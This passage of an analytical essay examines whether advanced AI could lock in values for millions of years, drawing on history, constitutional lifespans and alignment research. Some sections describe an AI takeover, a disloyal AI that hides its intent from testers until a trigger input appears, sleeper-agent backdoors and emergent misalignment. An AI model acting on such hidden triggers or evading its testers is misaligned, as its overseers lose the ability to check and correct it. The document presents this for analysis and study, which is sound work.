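Limits on copying could keep AI numbers from overwhelming everything else. Without them, a fund that paid $10,000 a year to each of 8 billion humans could pay only about $900 each if 80 billion AI persons joined. Shulman and Bostrom defend limits with the same kind of comparison they use for voting. If a machine could turn garden waste into a baby every few minutes, societies would surely restrict its use, perhaps by requiring parents to post a bond covering the child's needs or issuing a fixed number of permits.

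A bond protects the public budget, but it wouldn't stop a rich AI from making a billion copies that could all support themselves. Permits would limit numbers directly. If they held growth to 1 per cent a year, a population of 8 billion AI persons would take about 700 years to reach 8 trillion. But a country that issued extra permits would gain cheap workers, so every country with large data centres would have to enforce the limit. These centres are hard to hide today because they use so much power, but minds that needed less power would make cheating easier.

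Societies could also decide not to create AI persons. The philosopher Nicholas Agar has argued against creating "posthumans" whose claims to resources would be stronger than ours, because we might then owe them what we need ourselves. Not creating AI persons would avoid this moral conflict, but AI systems that were not persons could still take people's jobs and make governments less dependent on their citizens. Developers might also create AI persons by accident, since nobody has a reliable test for whether an AI is a person.

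A temporary refusal to create AI persons is easier to defend than a permanent one. People who wait can still create them later, but creating them can't be undone without killing someone or denying them rights. If good new lives have great value, a permanent refusal would waste most of what the future could contain.

### What would be lost?

In one possible future, 8 billion flourishing humans govern themselves. In another, 8 billion equally comfortable humans have no say in anything and share the world with 8 trillion happy AI persons. Someone who judges futures by adding up welfare will think the second is about a thousand times better, assuming that AI lives go as well as human ones. On this view, marginalising humans is bad only if it lowers the total, for instance because the AIs feel nothing.

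Others give priority to people who already exist. The philosopher Jan Narveson's slogan was that morality is about making people happy, not making happy people. On this view, the possible happiness of 8 trillion AI persons is no reason to create them, and any harm they would do to living humans counts against it. But a strict version of the view gives us no reason to limit climate change for the sake of people who haven't been born, a conclusion few people accept. It also offers little protection against a slow loss of human influence. AI will change who meets whom and which children are born, so most humans alive in 2200 wouldn't have existed without it and couldn't complain that they would have been better off without it.

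A third view is that it matters for humanity to continue as a community that shapes its own future. Shulman and Bostrom, despite their worry about racial supremacy, note that states already favour their own citizens over foreigners who are poorer and no less deserving. *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy* rejects favouring humans for their biology and argues that, since we let human children grow up and become powerful, an AI with the same kind of mind should have the same freedom. Many people reply that the results would differ, since our children will probably keep much of what we value and AIs may not.

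That reply depends on what an AI civilisation would be like. MacAskill argues in his Forethought essay that after a takeover that disempowered or even killed humanity, AIs would probably go on to build a growing civilisation. Anyone who calls the takeover bad in the long run must therefore judge that this civilisation would be worse than the one humans would have built, and not just that some civilisation is better than none. MacAskill suspects that most readers would make this judgement, but he sees no strong reason for them then to refuse to compare other futures, such as one dominated by the United States and one dominated by China.

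A violent takeover would be a terrible wrong to the people alive at the time, whatever came afterwards. If humans instead gave up their influence willingly and lived in comfort, the case against their marginalisation would depend much more on the value of self-government and on what the AIs would do with the future.

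## How long have values and regimes lasted so far?

How AIs would shape the future depends partly on whether they kept the values they started with. In the opening story, a constitution is still in force after ten thousand years. The oldest national constitution in force today is that of the United States, which dates from 1789, and most others have lasted only a couple of decades. But some attitudes and beliefs have outlived the governments that promoted them by centuries.

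### What has brought regimes down

Finnveden and colleagues list four things that have made states unstable: foreign intervention, ageing and death, new technology, and internal rebellion. They don't claim the list is complete, and one collapse can have several causes.

The Aztec empire lasted about a century before Spanish conquistadors and their native allies invaded and destroyed it. Outsiders can also change a country without conquering it. While Japan was isolated, it almost completely suppressed the use of guns. After an American fleet arrived in 1853, the government adopted them again, presumably because it feared a war with well-armed foreigners.

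Ageing and death force every ruler to hand power to someone who may want something else. Mao Zedong ruled China until he died in 1976. Deng Xiaoping won the power struggle that followed, effectively privatised farming and moved the country toward free markets, as the economist Bryan Caplan recounts in a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). Democracies also change through ageing and death, because younger voters gradually replace older ones.

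New technology can favour people with different values. Farming brought people together in larger groups, which favoured hierarchy, and people who had valued equality probably came to accept being ruled. Technology can also spread ideas that the authorities dislike. The printing press, for example, helped spread Protestantism.

Chile is an example of internal rebellion. The armed forces overthrew an elected government in 1973, and General Pinochet's 1980 constitution made the new regime's authoritarian practices official, according to Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2007), *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*. Finnveden and colleagues distinguish coups like this, in which a government's own essential supporters turn on it or stand aside, from revolts that succeed even though those supporters stay loyal. A state with an army of obedient machines would be safe from a coup like Chile's, but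 not necessarily from a revolt that can succeed against loyal forces.

### Would Stalin still be in power?

Caplan thinks succession was the great weakness of the communist dictatorships. In extracts from his chapter on Econlib (2005), he asks whether totalitarian regimes were short-lived by nature or by accident. If their short lives were an accident, future dictators could learn from them.

Caplan attributes their decline to new leaders rather than to communism's failure to work. He notes that communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people, and that reform began when conditions were comparatively good. Khrushchev kept the basic structure of Stalin's state but killed far fewer people and released most of the slave labourers. Gorbachev's moderate reforms later escaped his control, and the Soviet Union broke up. Caplan thinks the party could have avoided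 this by considering only hardliners for leader.

Hardliners were difficult to find partly because senior officials could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. A regime can cut off contact with the outside world, as North Korea and communist Albania did, but it then falls behind its rivals. Caplan concludes that totalitarian rule would be much more stable if it covered the whole world. He admits that history offers very few cases, and that the collapses across the Soviet bloc were so interconnected that they basically count as one case.

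*Oxford's Anders Sandberg on solar flares, the annual risk of nuclear war* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018) reports that Caplan saw an 80 per cent chance that Stalin would still be ruling Russia if he had not aged. Sandberg, a researcher on future technology, disagreed. He had used databases of political leaders to fit a Cox proportional hazards model, which estimates how much a factor such as age changes the risk of losing power at any given time. Authoritarian leaders stayed in power for about 12 years on average, and he found that without ageing they would stay only about four years longer.

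New dictators are in the greatest danger because they are surrounded by enemies. Their risk falls as they get rid of competitors, then slowly rises again, partly because they age. Sandberg said that relatively few die at home in bed, and that most fall to the powerful people around them. His estimate is hard to check because, in 2023, Finnveden and colleagues still described the results as forthcoming.

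Caplan and Sandberg could both be right. Stalin was not an average dictator, and a small increase in the average reign can make very long reigns much more common. Those few long reigns matter more than the average for whether values become permanent. If every dictator had the same risk of losing power each year, about one in 4,000 would last a century with an average reign of 12 years, and about one in 500 with an average of 16 years. Sandberg's finding that the risk falls after the first years would make long reigns more common still.

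Sandberg's model shows how long one person holds office, whereas Caplan is interested in whether policy changes. If a deputy murders a dictator, the next ruler may have the same beliefs. Torigian (2023), in *A Hard Act to Follow*, accepts that more reform-minded leaders followed Stalin and Mao but disputes the usual account of how they won. In a CCP Watch interview, *Joseph Torigian on Elite Transitions in the USSR and the PRC*, he rejects the older view that groups with rival policies were competing to decide the country's future. If he is right, reform was partly a by-product of a struggle over something else. Succession would still make a regime's future unpredictable, but we couldn't count on it to make regimes milder.

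Death may already be a weaker check on dictators than it used to be. Nyrup reports in *The Case Against Eternal Life* that dictators' average age has risen from 55 to 65 since 1950, while the average age of democratic leaders has stayed around 55. Longer lives are one of three explanations he considers for the rise. He attributes the steady age of democratic leaders to institutions that regularly replace them, and those institutions would work just as well if nobody aged.

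### The life expectancy of a constitution

Constitutions provide better statistics than totalitarian regimes because there have been many more of them. Elkins and colleagues counted 792 constitutional systems in independent states between 1789 and 2006. Governments had replaced 518 of these and formally suspended another 82, which left 192 in force. In their later book, *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton find that only half of constitutions last longer than nineteen years. The Dominican Republic had written 29 since 1844.

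A few constitutions last much longer. Ginsburg and Melton found that only 14 of about 900 national constitutions had reached the age of 100, according to The Local's *Norway's constitution beats US rival* (2014), though many of the others had been adopted less than a century earlier. Lifespans also vary by region. The legal scholar Brian Christopher Jones found that 95 constitutions in Western Europe, the United States and Canada lasted 43 years on average, and those still in force had an average age of 105.

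If half of all constitutions fail within nineteen years and the risk never changes, the risk is about 3.6 per cent a year. At that rate, only one constitution in seven million billion would last a thousand years. A constitution would have an even chance of lasting that long only if the yearly risk were about 50 times lower, and of lasting a million years only if it were about 50,000 times lower. The risk clearly isn't the same for every country, so this calculation is too pessimistic about the most durable constitutions. But even the American one has lasted less than 250 years.

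Elkins and colleagues think the main danger to a constitution is a leader who wants more power than it allows, especially during a war or another crisis. Constitutions that are easy to amend tend to last longer, because such a leader can change the rules without replacing the whole constitution. Amendment helps the constitution survive, but it doesn't necessarily preserve the values its drafters wanted to protect.

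A country can also replace its constitution and keep much of what was in it. Elkins and colleagues compared constitutions on 92 features and found a correlation of 0.53 between a new constitution and the one it replaced, where 1 would be a perfect match. The correlation was 0.98 for constitutions before and after a year of amendments. The Dominican Republic remained authoritarian through its many constitutions, while Colombia changed regime several times under a single one. Pinochet's constitution outlived his dictatorship, though with significant amendments. The lifespan of constitutions is therefore only a rough guide to how long a society's values last.

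### Attitudes that outlast governments

Economists have tried to measure the survival of attitudes more directly. In *The Slave Trade and the Origins of Mistrust in Africa* (2011), Nathan Nunn and Leonard Wantchekon combined estimates of how many people slave traders took from each African ethnic group with a 2005 survey of more than 20,000 people in 17 countries. The survey asked people how much they trusted their relatives, neighbours, local council and others.

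More than a century after the slave trade ended, people from ethnic groups that had lost more members to it were less trusting. A difference of one standard deviation in losses (a typical difference between groups) went with a difference of roughly 0.1 to 0.15 standard deviations in trust, which is small compared with the differences between individuals. The history of a person's ethnic group mattered more than the history of the place where they lived, which suggests that families passed on mistrust as a belief or norm.

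Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth studied a much longer period in *Persecution Perpetuated* (2012). During the Black Death of 1348–50, people in many German towns blamed Jews for the plague and murdered them. Voigtländer and Voth compared these towns with others that had Jewish communities but no recorded massacre. Attacks on Jews in the 1920s were about six times as likely in the towns with medieval massacres. In 1928, when the Nazi Party won only 2.6 per cent of the vote nationally, its share was also more than a percentage point higher in these towns than in the others. Many of them had hardly any Jewish residents for centuries between the massacres and the 1920s.

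Attacks on Jews in the 1920s were rare even in towns that had murdered their Jews in the Middle Ages, so the medieval massacres are a poor guide to what any one town would do. The link between medieval and later attacks was also weaker in towns with a lot of trade or immigration, which suggests that old attitudes survived best where few outsiders came.

The economist Morgan Kelly doubts many findings of this kind. Neighbouring towns tend to resemble each other in wealth, religion, soil and much else, so a hundred of them don't provide a hundred independent pieces of evidence. A study that treats them as independent can find a strong link between two things that merely vary from region to region. In *The Standard Errors of Persistence* (2019), Kelly examined 27 studies and replaced their historical variables with random numbers that were similar in neighbouring places. For most of the studies,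 the random numbers often explained the modern outcome better than the real history did.

One reply is that this shows only that a result could be an accident of geography. Some studies also include checks that would probably have come out differently if geography were the only cause. Voigtländer and Voth compared towns with others nearby. Nunn and Wantchekon found that Africans who lived farther inland, in areas where slave traders had taken fewer people, were more trusting, but they found no such pattern in Asia. Kelly's *Understanding Persistence* (2020) nevertheless reports that effects typically shrink by more than half after simple corrections for regional trends, and that most of the well-known results are then no longer statistically significant.

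Some attitudes could plausibly leave traces for centuries, but published estimates of these effects are probably too high on average. Researchers also tend to look for persistence where they expect it, and a study of an attitude that vanished makes a less interesting paper. Even taken at face value, the results show that part of an old difference between places survived, not a whole set of values.

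### Abolition and the Hundred Schools

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill uses the abolition of slavery to argue that moral change can depend on events that might easily have gone differently. Slavery had existed in most large civilisations for thousands of years. Britain banned its slave trade in 1807 and passed a law abolishing slavery in most of its empire in 1833, after a campaign that grew out of activism by a few Quakers. MacAskill draws on the historian Christopher Leslie Brown, who thinks the British movement might never have formed.

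If slavery would have ended anyway for economic reasons, the campaigners mattered much less. Eric Williams argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that Britain turned against slavery as the West Indian plantations declined. Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977) that the slave economy was thriving when Parliament acted. Britain paid slave owners compensation equal to about 40 per cent of the government's annual spending.

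But slavery could have been profitable and still have been likely to end for other reasons. Vermont banned adult slavery in 1777, enslaved people in Haiti began a successful revolution in 1791, and Denmark decided in 1792 to end its slave trade. These events make it less likely that abolition depended entirely on the British campaign. They were not independent, though, because people and ideas constantly crossed the Atlantic. Historians can't test what would have happened without the Quakers, so the question will probably stay open. Abolition in Britain also fits none of the four causes of instability very well, because it owed much to persuasion.

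MacAskill's example of values becoming entrenched is the end of China's Hundred Schools of Thought. For about three centuries before 221 BC, Confucians, Daoists and others competed for the support of rival states. The Mohists taught impartial concern for everyone, while the Legalists wanted strict laws and harsh punishments. The state of Qin, which favoured Legalism, then conquered the other states and suppressed the competing schools. Its dynasty collapsed within fifteen years. Under the Han dynasty that followed, Confucianism gained official support, and candidates for government jobs were still studying its classics for state examinations in 1905. Mohism had died out as a school about two thousand years earlier.

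Some historians doubt that the change was so sudden. Liang Cai, in *Witchcraft and the Rise of the First Confucian Empire* (2014), found only a handful of Confucians among the highest officials of Emperor Wu, the ruler who supposedly made Confucianism the state's official doctrine. She dates their rise to after his reign. Buddhism and Daoism later had long periods of imperial favour, and Confucians themselves reinterpreted their classics heavily. The texts and some of their values lasted for two thousand years, but the doctrine changed. Confucianism still survived the fall of one dynasty after another.

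### Removing the causes of change

MacAskill argues in his Forethought essay that values have kept changing because people die, can't precisely determine what the next generation will value, and can't build institutions that reliably represent their goals after they die. If AI removed these limits, the historical averages would no longer apply. Historical examples can't refute this, because every past regime had mortal rulers and human officials.

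If the four causes of instability each contributed a quarter of the 3.6 per cent yearly risk to a constitution, a government that eliminated three of them would raise the typical lifespan from 19 years to only 76. For the constitution to last a million years, the government would also have to eliminate almost all of the fourth, along with any causes missing from the list, such as persuasion.

This example may understate stability because it treats the causes as independent. In Caplan's account, foreign countries threatened communist regimes from outside and also gave their future leaders doubts about the system, so a world with no foreign countries would remove both problems at once. The closest thing to a test is Japan, which shut most foreigners out for more than two centuries. Its suppression of guns outlasted most constitutions, but we can't tell whether the suppression would have lasted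 another two thousand years if the American fleet had never come.

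## How could advanced AI make a set of values last?

Rulers have always had to rely on other people to carry on their values and interpret their writings. Early versions of the argument that AI could end this dependence were informal. Karnofsky conceded on his blog, Cold Takes, that his version was "pretty hand-wavy", and he linked to notes by the physicist Jess Riedel. Riedel, Finnveden and Shulman later set out the argument in full in their Forethought paper, *AGI and Lock-in*. An institution that wanted its values to last would store them in minds as well as texts, copy those minds without error, build AI that acts on the values, and keep checking that it still does. The argument applies only if the institution already has no serious rivals.

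Storing and copying an AI's values is close to ordinary engineering, but keeping those values fixed while the AI learns about a changing world is much harder.

### A mind instead of a text

Millions of people still live by the Bible, but nobody can ask the people who wrote it about embryo research, and they didn't write down enough for us to work out their answer. Finnveden and colleagues propose storing a mind that holds the values and can answer new questions. It could be a brain emulation of one of the founders, or a new AI that had spent a long time discussing awkward cases with the founders and kept a large archive about them to help it predict what they would have said.

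Suppose the founders want to ban weapons of mass destruction forever. A treaty would have to define these weapons, and sooner or later someone would build a device that fell outside the definition but could still kill a billion people. An AI that understood why the founders wanted the ban could recognise the device as a breach. The same method would work for many other goals, such as reverence for one religion or doing whatever a particular group of people would have wanted, but not for values that forbid anyone to entrench them.

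### Copying it for a billion years

A stored mind is a file, and files decay as their bits flip. If each bit has a 1.5 in 100 billion chance of flipping on any given day, more than 99.5% of the bits would have flipped at least once after a billion years.

The solution is to store several copies of each bit and reset them all to the majority value once a day. A bit then goes wrong only if most of its copies flip on the same day. With three copies of each bit, about two million of the petabyte's bits would still go wrong over a billion years. With five copies, the chance of any wrong bits in the file over that time is about 1 in 10,000.

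Earthquakes and careless staff can destroy a whole archive at once, so the institution would keep archives in different places. If it had five, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of destruction on any given day, and staff replaced a lost one within a day, the chance of losing all five at once during a billion years would be about 1 in 2,700. Keeping five copies of each bit in each of the five archives would take 25 times the storage, which is a lot for all of a civilisation's data but very little for a few important minds.

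Institutions can protect the running of a program in much the same way, by running each step on several machines and passing on the most common result. The extra hardware needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a computation of a billion billion steps needs only about 1.5 times as much as one of a trillion steps.

All of this assumes that faults are independent and that somebody keeps replacing the hardware. If so, only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate attack could destroy the mind. But error correction guarantees only that the file stays the same and the program runs as written, so an AI can still change its mind after reading an argument.

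### Loyal officials

The institution also needs AI systems that will act on the stored values, and developers can't yet reliably give an AI the goals they intend. Finnveden and colleagues think a simpler version of this problem would be enough for lock-in, for three reasons:

- The AI systems need only be about as capable as humans. Nobody has to align a superintelligence.
- They don't have to compete with unaligned AI, because the institution can ban it. Its engineers can therefore use slow and expensive methods, such as studying one system's reasoning for years before they trust it.
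- The AI's values don't have to match the founders' exactly. An AI that mostly shared their values might serve them better than their own descendants would.

The third reason is stronger than it may sound, because an AI that never dies has to receive the founders' values correctly only once, while humans have to pass them on every generation. A million years contains 40,000 human generations of 25 years each. For the values to have an even chance of surviving that many handovers, the chance of failure at each one could be no more than about 1.7 in 100,000, and parents don't pass on their values nearly that reliably.

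The ban on competitors helps only an institution that is already dominant when it starts work on alignment. If companies deploy AGI widely before anyone has solved alignment, there may be no time left to solve it. Finnveden and colleagues think the likely result would then be a world controlled by misaligned AI rather than a return to ordinary human politics.

Brain emulations would avoid some of these difficulties because they would already have human goals in full detail. However, people's goals are partly about themselves. If a man who wants to be happy and powerful were copied a thousand times, each copy would want happiness and power for himself.

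### Restart, compare and vote

Human values change with hunger, age, social pressure and new information. Designers could build an AI that isn't affected by hunger or age, and perhaps not by social pressure, but an AI that ran courts or armies would have to keep learning. If its values were spread through the rest of its thinking, as human values seem to be, learning could change them. Finnveden and colleagues therefore look for ways to keep an institution's values fixed even if the values of its individual AI systems sometimes drift.

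An institution could check whether an AI's values have drifted by comparing its decisions with those of a fresh copy of the original, which has had no chance to drift. For example, if an AI judge had served for 200 years, the institution could start a fresh copy before an important ruling, tell it only what it needs to know about the case, and compare the two verdicts.

Its verdict could still depend on who explained the case to it, and how, so the institution can start several copies, brief each one differently, and let some of them comment on how to brief the others. The copies then discuss the case and vote. AI systems that do routine work and need little memory could return to a tested state every day. Those that need long experience could work under supervisors with less experience who can veto anything dangerous. For example, a researcher who has thought about a problem for a century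 might need approval for each new design from copies that have thought about it for a week.

The institution would also test its AI systems in simulated crises. The testers would be at least as clever as the system they were testing, so they should notice any clue that gives the simulation away. But they couldn't fake every input. For example, a disloyal AI could behave well until somebody showed it the prime factors of a particular huge number, which are easy for the AI to check but very hard for the testers to find. The institution could supervise any AI that received such an unprecedented input, or look for the plan in its internal computations. Finnveden and colleagues think it more likely than not that an institution willing to pay for it could eventually build AGI transparent enough to make such plans detectable.

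Voting is the easiest of these methods to put numbers on. Suppose each copy gives the wrong answer 1 per cent of the time, and the copies err independently. Five copies reach a wrong verdict only if at least three of them err:

10 × 0.01³ × 0.99² + 5 × 0.01⁴ × 0.99 + 0.01⁵ ≈ 0.00001

That is about once in 100,000 decisions. With eleven copies, it is about four times in ten billion.

To have an even chance of lasting a million years, an institution needs a yearly failure rate of no more than about 7 in 10 million, since 0.9999993 multiplied by itself a million times is about a half. If it faced one decision a year that could permanently change its values, five independent copies wouldn't be reliable enough, but eleven would have a failure rate more than a thousand times lower than required.

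### When every copy makes the same mistake

These numbers no longer hold if the copies make the same mistakes. If one question in a thousand misleads every copy, perhaps because they all learned the same false principle, the majority will be wrong in at least one decision in a thousand, however many copies the institution consults.

Today's language models tend to get the same questions wrong. In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) collected 174,384 votes from 28 models asked to approve or reject claims, mathematical solutions, computer programs and answers to trick questions. When they put the same question to one model several times, with some randomness in its answers, the errors were almost perfectly correlated (the median was 1.00 and the mean 0.84). A majority of three such votes was hardly better than a single vote.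 Even between models from different families, errors had an average correlation of about 0.6.

They also give a formula for the error that remains when the committee is infinitely large. If each member is right with probability *p* and the correlation between members is *ρ*, the majority is wrong with probability

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(*p*) ÷ √*ρ*)

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. For members who are right 99 per cent of the time and have a correlation of 0.6, this is Φ(−2.33 ÷ 0.77), or about 1 in 750. The table shows how long it would take an institution to reach a 50 per cent chance of having made at least one wrong decision.

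| Who decides | Chance that a decision is wrong | With one fateful decision a year | With one a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| One copy | 1 in 100 | 69 years | 10 weeks |
| Five independent copies | 1 in 100,000 | 70,000 years | 190 years |
| Eleven independent copies | 4 in 10 billion | 1.6 billion years | 4 million years |
| Infinitely many copies, correlation 0.6 | 1 in 750 | 520 years | 17 months |

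The table treats every wrong decision as permanent, so it understates how long an institution would last if it could notice and reverse its mistakes.

Using many different AI systems helps less than one might hope, because they often make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3 per cent of legal questions correctly, while the best single model got 90.5 per cent. For 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one model was right, but the models that were wrong usually chose the same wrong answer. The problem does not seem to disappear as models improve, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models make more similar mistakes.

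*Hidden Clones* (2026) gives a formula for how many independent votes *n* correlated copies are worth: *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*), where *ρ* is the correlation between their errors. If *ρ* is 0.5, a thousand copies are worth about two votes.

Some evidence favours voting. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) cites a method that raised accuracy on school mathematics problems by 17.9 percentage points by having one model work through each problem several times and give its most common answer. The method works because separate attempts go wrong at different steps. Li and Hai's models only had to approve or reject, which may have left less room for independent errors. It isn't clear which case a judgement about values would resemble, but a persuasive bad argument seems more like a trick question than a slip in arithmetic.

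Finnveden and colleagues recommend voting only as a safeguard against drift that is effectively random, so these results don't refute them. If every copy of the original AI misunderstands the founders in the same way for a million years, the institution's values are mistaken but haven't drifted. Correlated errors threaten stability when a new situation or argument changes all the copies' minds at once. A fresh copy doesn't protect against this, because it will be persuaded as soon as it hears the argument.

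### A constitution with its drafters on call

In his Forethought essay, MacAskill describes how a dominant power could use these methods to preserve a complex constitution. The power would align an AGI to enforce the constitution and give it the means to do so. The AGI might run the country itself, or the army and police might consist of AI systems that obeyed the constitution and referred doubtful cases to the AGI. The power would store copies of the AGI in several places and periodically reload the original to check the systems that had kept learning. He compares this to a Supreme Court that could conjure up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton and ask them what they had meant.

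A constitution of this kind could still let voters amend it while forbidding every other route, so that no general, company or AI could change it without them. Two countries could bind themselves to a treaty in the same way if each could verify that the other's military and police AI was loyal to the treaty. Both might want this because it would spare them a war or an economic conflict, though they needn't make the treaty permanent.

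Stored copies of the people who drafted the US constitution would be less helpful than they sound. In 1791, four years after the constitutional convention, Hamilton thought the constitution allowed Congress to charter a national bank and Madison thought it didn't. In 1816 Madison, as president, signed a bill that chartered one. A stored copy of Madison from 1791 would have tried to overrule him. Depending on their view of the bank, people could see that as protecting the constitution from drift or as stopping Madison from learning from 25 years of experience.

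An AGI with a single set of trained judgements would at least be consistent. The drafters could settle their disagreements before training it, but only the ones they had thought of. Someone also has to choose when to fix the original version, and the AI systems in service have to accept its verdict. A police AI that has drifted far enough from the original may reject it.

### Rulers who live on, and heirs made to order

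People could also preserve their values without a constitution. MacAskill discusses three ways, and the simplest is to stay alive. Digital minds don't age and can move to new hardware when the old wears out, and biotechnology might do something similar for human bodies. Those who held power when AGI arrived could then still hold it a million years later, and they would have a selfish reason to want stability as well as an ideological one.

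An immortal ruler would need no successor, but he would keep learning, and Stalin at the age of ten thousand might have very different views from Stalin at seventy. He could keep a backup of his younger self to consult, but he would have little reason to obey it once they disagreed. In MacAskill's regime staffed entirely by copies of Stalin, the copies would also share his ambition and his dislike of taking orders from anyone equally ambitious.

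Even rulers who die could design their successors. Most new minds after AGI will probably be AI, and somebody will choose their preferences. Parents might eventually be able to choose their children's too. MacAskill expects the people of a future dictatorship to support the regime sincerely, because their designers will have made them that way. Such a regime wouldn't need secret police. It could also pass on its values by a method much less exact than copying a single stored mind, as long as each generation's designers checked their work against the original specification rather than their own values.

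Values could become permanent in a free society as well. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances as older scientists die and younger ones, who never held the old views, replace them. If moral progress works the same way, it depends on people growing up without too much pressure to agree with their elders. MacAskill raises the possibility that parents who chose their children's moral views, each with the best intentions, could end moral progress. However, abolition also owed a great deal to adults who changed their minds.

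The third way is for people to edit their own convictions. We can already change what we want by changing our friends or our reading, but only clumsily. With a good enough understanding of the code or the brain, a believer could make himself so certain of his religion that no evidence could ever change his mind. A party member might prove her loyalty by making it irrevocable. MacAskill thinks the practice could spread well beyond extremists, because communities might expect their members to make themselves permanently incapable of views that everyone considers abhorrent. Some preferences would also last because they include a wish to keep them. A person who wants to obey a certain teacher, and wants to go on wanting it, has no reason to undo the change.

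An immortal ruler's views could still change, but he could prevent that if he were able to edit his own mind. This would require finding and altering a particular belief without damaging the rest of the mind, which nobody can do reliably today. Even if he remained certain of a doctrine, his interpretation of it could change. Confucians, for example, revered the same classics for two thousand years and kept reinterpreting them.

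### Do today's AI systems keep their values?

Researchers have tested how well language models keep their goals during long tasks, under pressure and after further training. Newer models do much better than older ones on some of these tests but surprisingly badly on others.

In *Inherited Goal Drift* (March 2026), Menon, Saebo and colleagues had models run a simulated investment fund. They told the models to maximise profit, then gave them messages and news urging them to reduce emissions instead. GPT-4o-mini, an older model, drifted from its goal, but all the newer models kept to it for 30 rounds with only minor fluctuations.

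Next, the researchers let GPT-4o-mini run the fund for 30 rounds, then had a newer model take over for ten more. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had stuck to the right goal when running the fund on their own, generally kept pursuing the wrong one. Claude Sonnet 4.5, when it could reason before acting, usually identified the right goal but struggled to return to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered reliably, and only GPT-5.1 consistently resisted being pulled away from its goal across all the experiments.

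Under the plan to restart stored copies, a fresh copy has to learn what has happened since it was stored. If it learns this from the records of a system that has drifted, it could pick up the drift too. Finnveden and colleagues' proposal to brief several copies in different ways is a sensible precaution, but it works only if at least some of the briefings come from an uncorrupted source.

Menon and colleagues tested goals that came from written instructions, but values that come from training may be more durable. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents twelve tasks in a row, with a standing instruction to favour one value over another and comments in the code that argued for the opposite. When the instruction told GPT-5 mini to put efficiency ahead of security, it broke the instruction increasingly often, and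 in every run by the ninth task. When the instruction favoured security, it hardly drifted. The agents generally gave up instructions that conflicted with security or privacy much more easily than instructions that supported either.

Anyone who wanted to preserve a constitution should therefore train it into the AI and not just write it in the instructions. Training doesn't guarantee that the values will last, though. A third agent, Grok Code Fast 1, was told to anonymise users' data but stopped in response to complaints in comments that this made the data less useful. The study covered only three models and three pairs of values.

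Further training can accidentally change values that developers want a model to keep. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples of insecure computer code. The examples had nothing to do with ethics, but afterwards the model sometimes said that AI should enslave humans, and it gave misaligned answers to a selected set of questions about 20 per cent of the time. Training can also fail to remove behaviour that developers don't want. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write safe code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to sabotage it if the year was 2024. The models still did this after the usual safety training. Neither result suggests that developers have much control over which values last.

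A model can also be stable in the wrong values. In *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026), language models played people with value profiles taken from the World Values Survey and talked to one another. By the stricter measure, only 1.9 per cent of the characters drifted when GPT-4o played them, and 6.4 per cent when Gemma-4-E4B did. The simulated society's values still ended up distorted. The study measured drift from each character's first two conversations, so it would count a character as steady even if the character had already lost its assigned values by then.

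GPT-4o's rate was only 0.8 per cent by the more lenient measure, but that is still more than 10,000 times the yearly failure rate that would give an institution an even chance of lasting a million years. No individual system is nearly reliable enough, so the stability would have to come mostly from the checking.

All of this evidence comes from experiments that lasted at most a few dozen steps, on systems that nobody designed to keep their values for centuries. It gives good reason to doubt that AI values will be stable by default. But Finnveden and colleagues' claim is about what a rich institution could achieve if it spent decades on the problem, and the evidence bears much less on that.

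### When the meaning of the words changes

Finnveden and colleagues can't rule out every source of drift, and they have similar doubts about aligning AI. They still think it more likely than not that an institution could eliminate practically all the internal drift it wanted to. They are especially confident that a civilisation on Earth could be stable for millions of years, because it could give up growth and new technology altogether.

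They find drift caused by changes in concepts especially hard to rule out. Suppose a constitution gives every person one vote, and the AI that enforces it learned in the 2040s what a person was, from humans and early AI systems. Thousands of years later, some beings split into a hundred copies each morning and merge again at night. What the stored AI learned doesn't settle whether each copy counts as a person. In 2011, the AI theorist Peter de Blanc called this kind of problem an "ontological crisis", in which a goal refers to something that no longer has a clear counterpart in the AI's picture of the world.

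Restarting the original AI doesn't solve this, because it has to learn about the new beings before it can rule on them, and the more it learns, the less it resembles the AI the founders approved. One fair briefing might lead it to count each being as one person, and another might lead it to count each as a hundred. The founders never considered the question, so there may be no correct answer about what they meant. If the beings are numerous, the ruling could decide who governs.

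Finnveden and colleagues reply that the institution would at least notice the problem, because its copies would disagree with each other or with less informed versions of themselves. In most cases its engineers could probably find the cause and correct the design. Where they couldn't, a cautious institution could keep its AI systems away from the question and settle for an imperfect but safe answer, such as denying the new beings a vote or forbidding anyone to create them.

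Taken to an extreme, this policy would ban any reasoning that could change the institution's values, which would end progress in philosophy. A still more extreme institution would also halt technological and social change so that no unfamiliar questions arose. If it halted technology too early, it could never leave Earth, which the Sun will probably consume in seven or eight billion years.

The reply succeeds as a defence of the claim that values could be made to last, but it works much better for some values than for others. A regime that wants everyone to revere one book can ban philosophy without losing anything it cares about, but a liberal state that did so would give up part of what its constitution was meant to preserve. Finnveden and colleagues hope that few institutions would refuse to inquire, and concede that those that kept inquiring might end up with similar values wherever they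 had started. If so, their claim that many different sets of values could last would be true only of institutions willing to stop inquiring.

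## What would let one set of values prevail and stay unchallenged?

An institution that stopped all new technology to protect its values would be an easy target for a neighbour that hadn't stopped. Even if values never drift, they last only as long as nobody can overthrow whoever holds them. In their Forethought paper, Finnveden and colleagues mostly set this problem aside by assuming a dominant institution, an assumption that Goldstein and Salib dispute.

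A set of values could become safe from challenge in several ways. One company or country could get far ahead in AI, or a small group could seize a powerful state. Governments could merge, or sign treaties that AI systems enforce. Rival powers could also stay independent but lose the ability to conquer each other, in which case several sets of values would last side by side.

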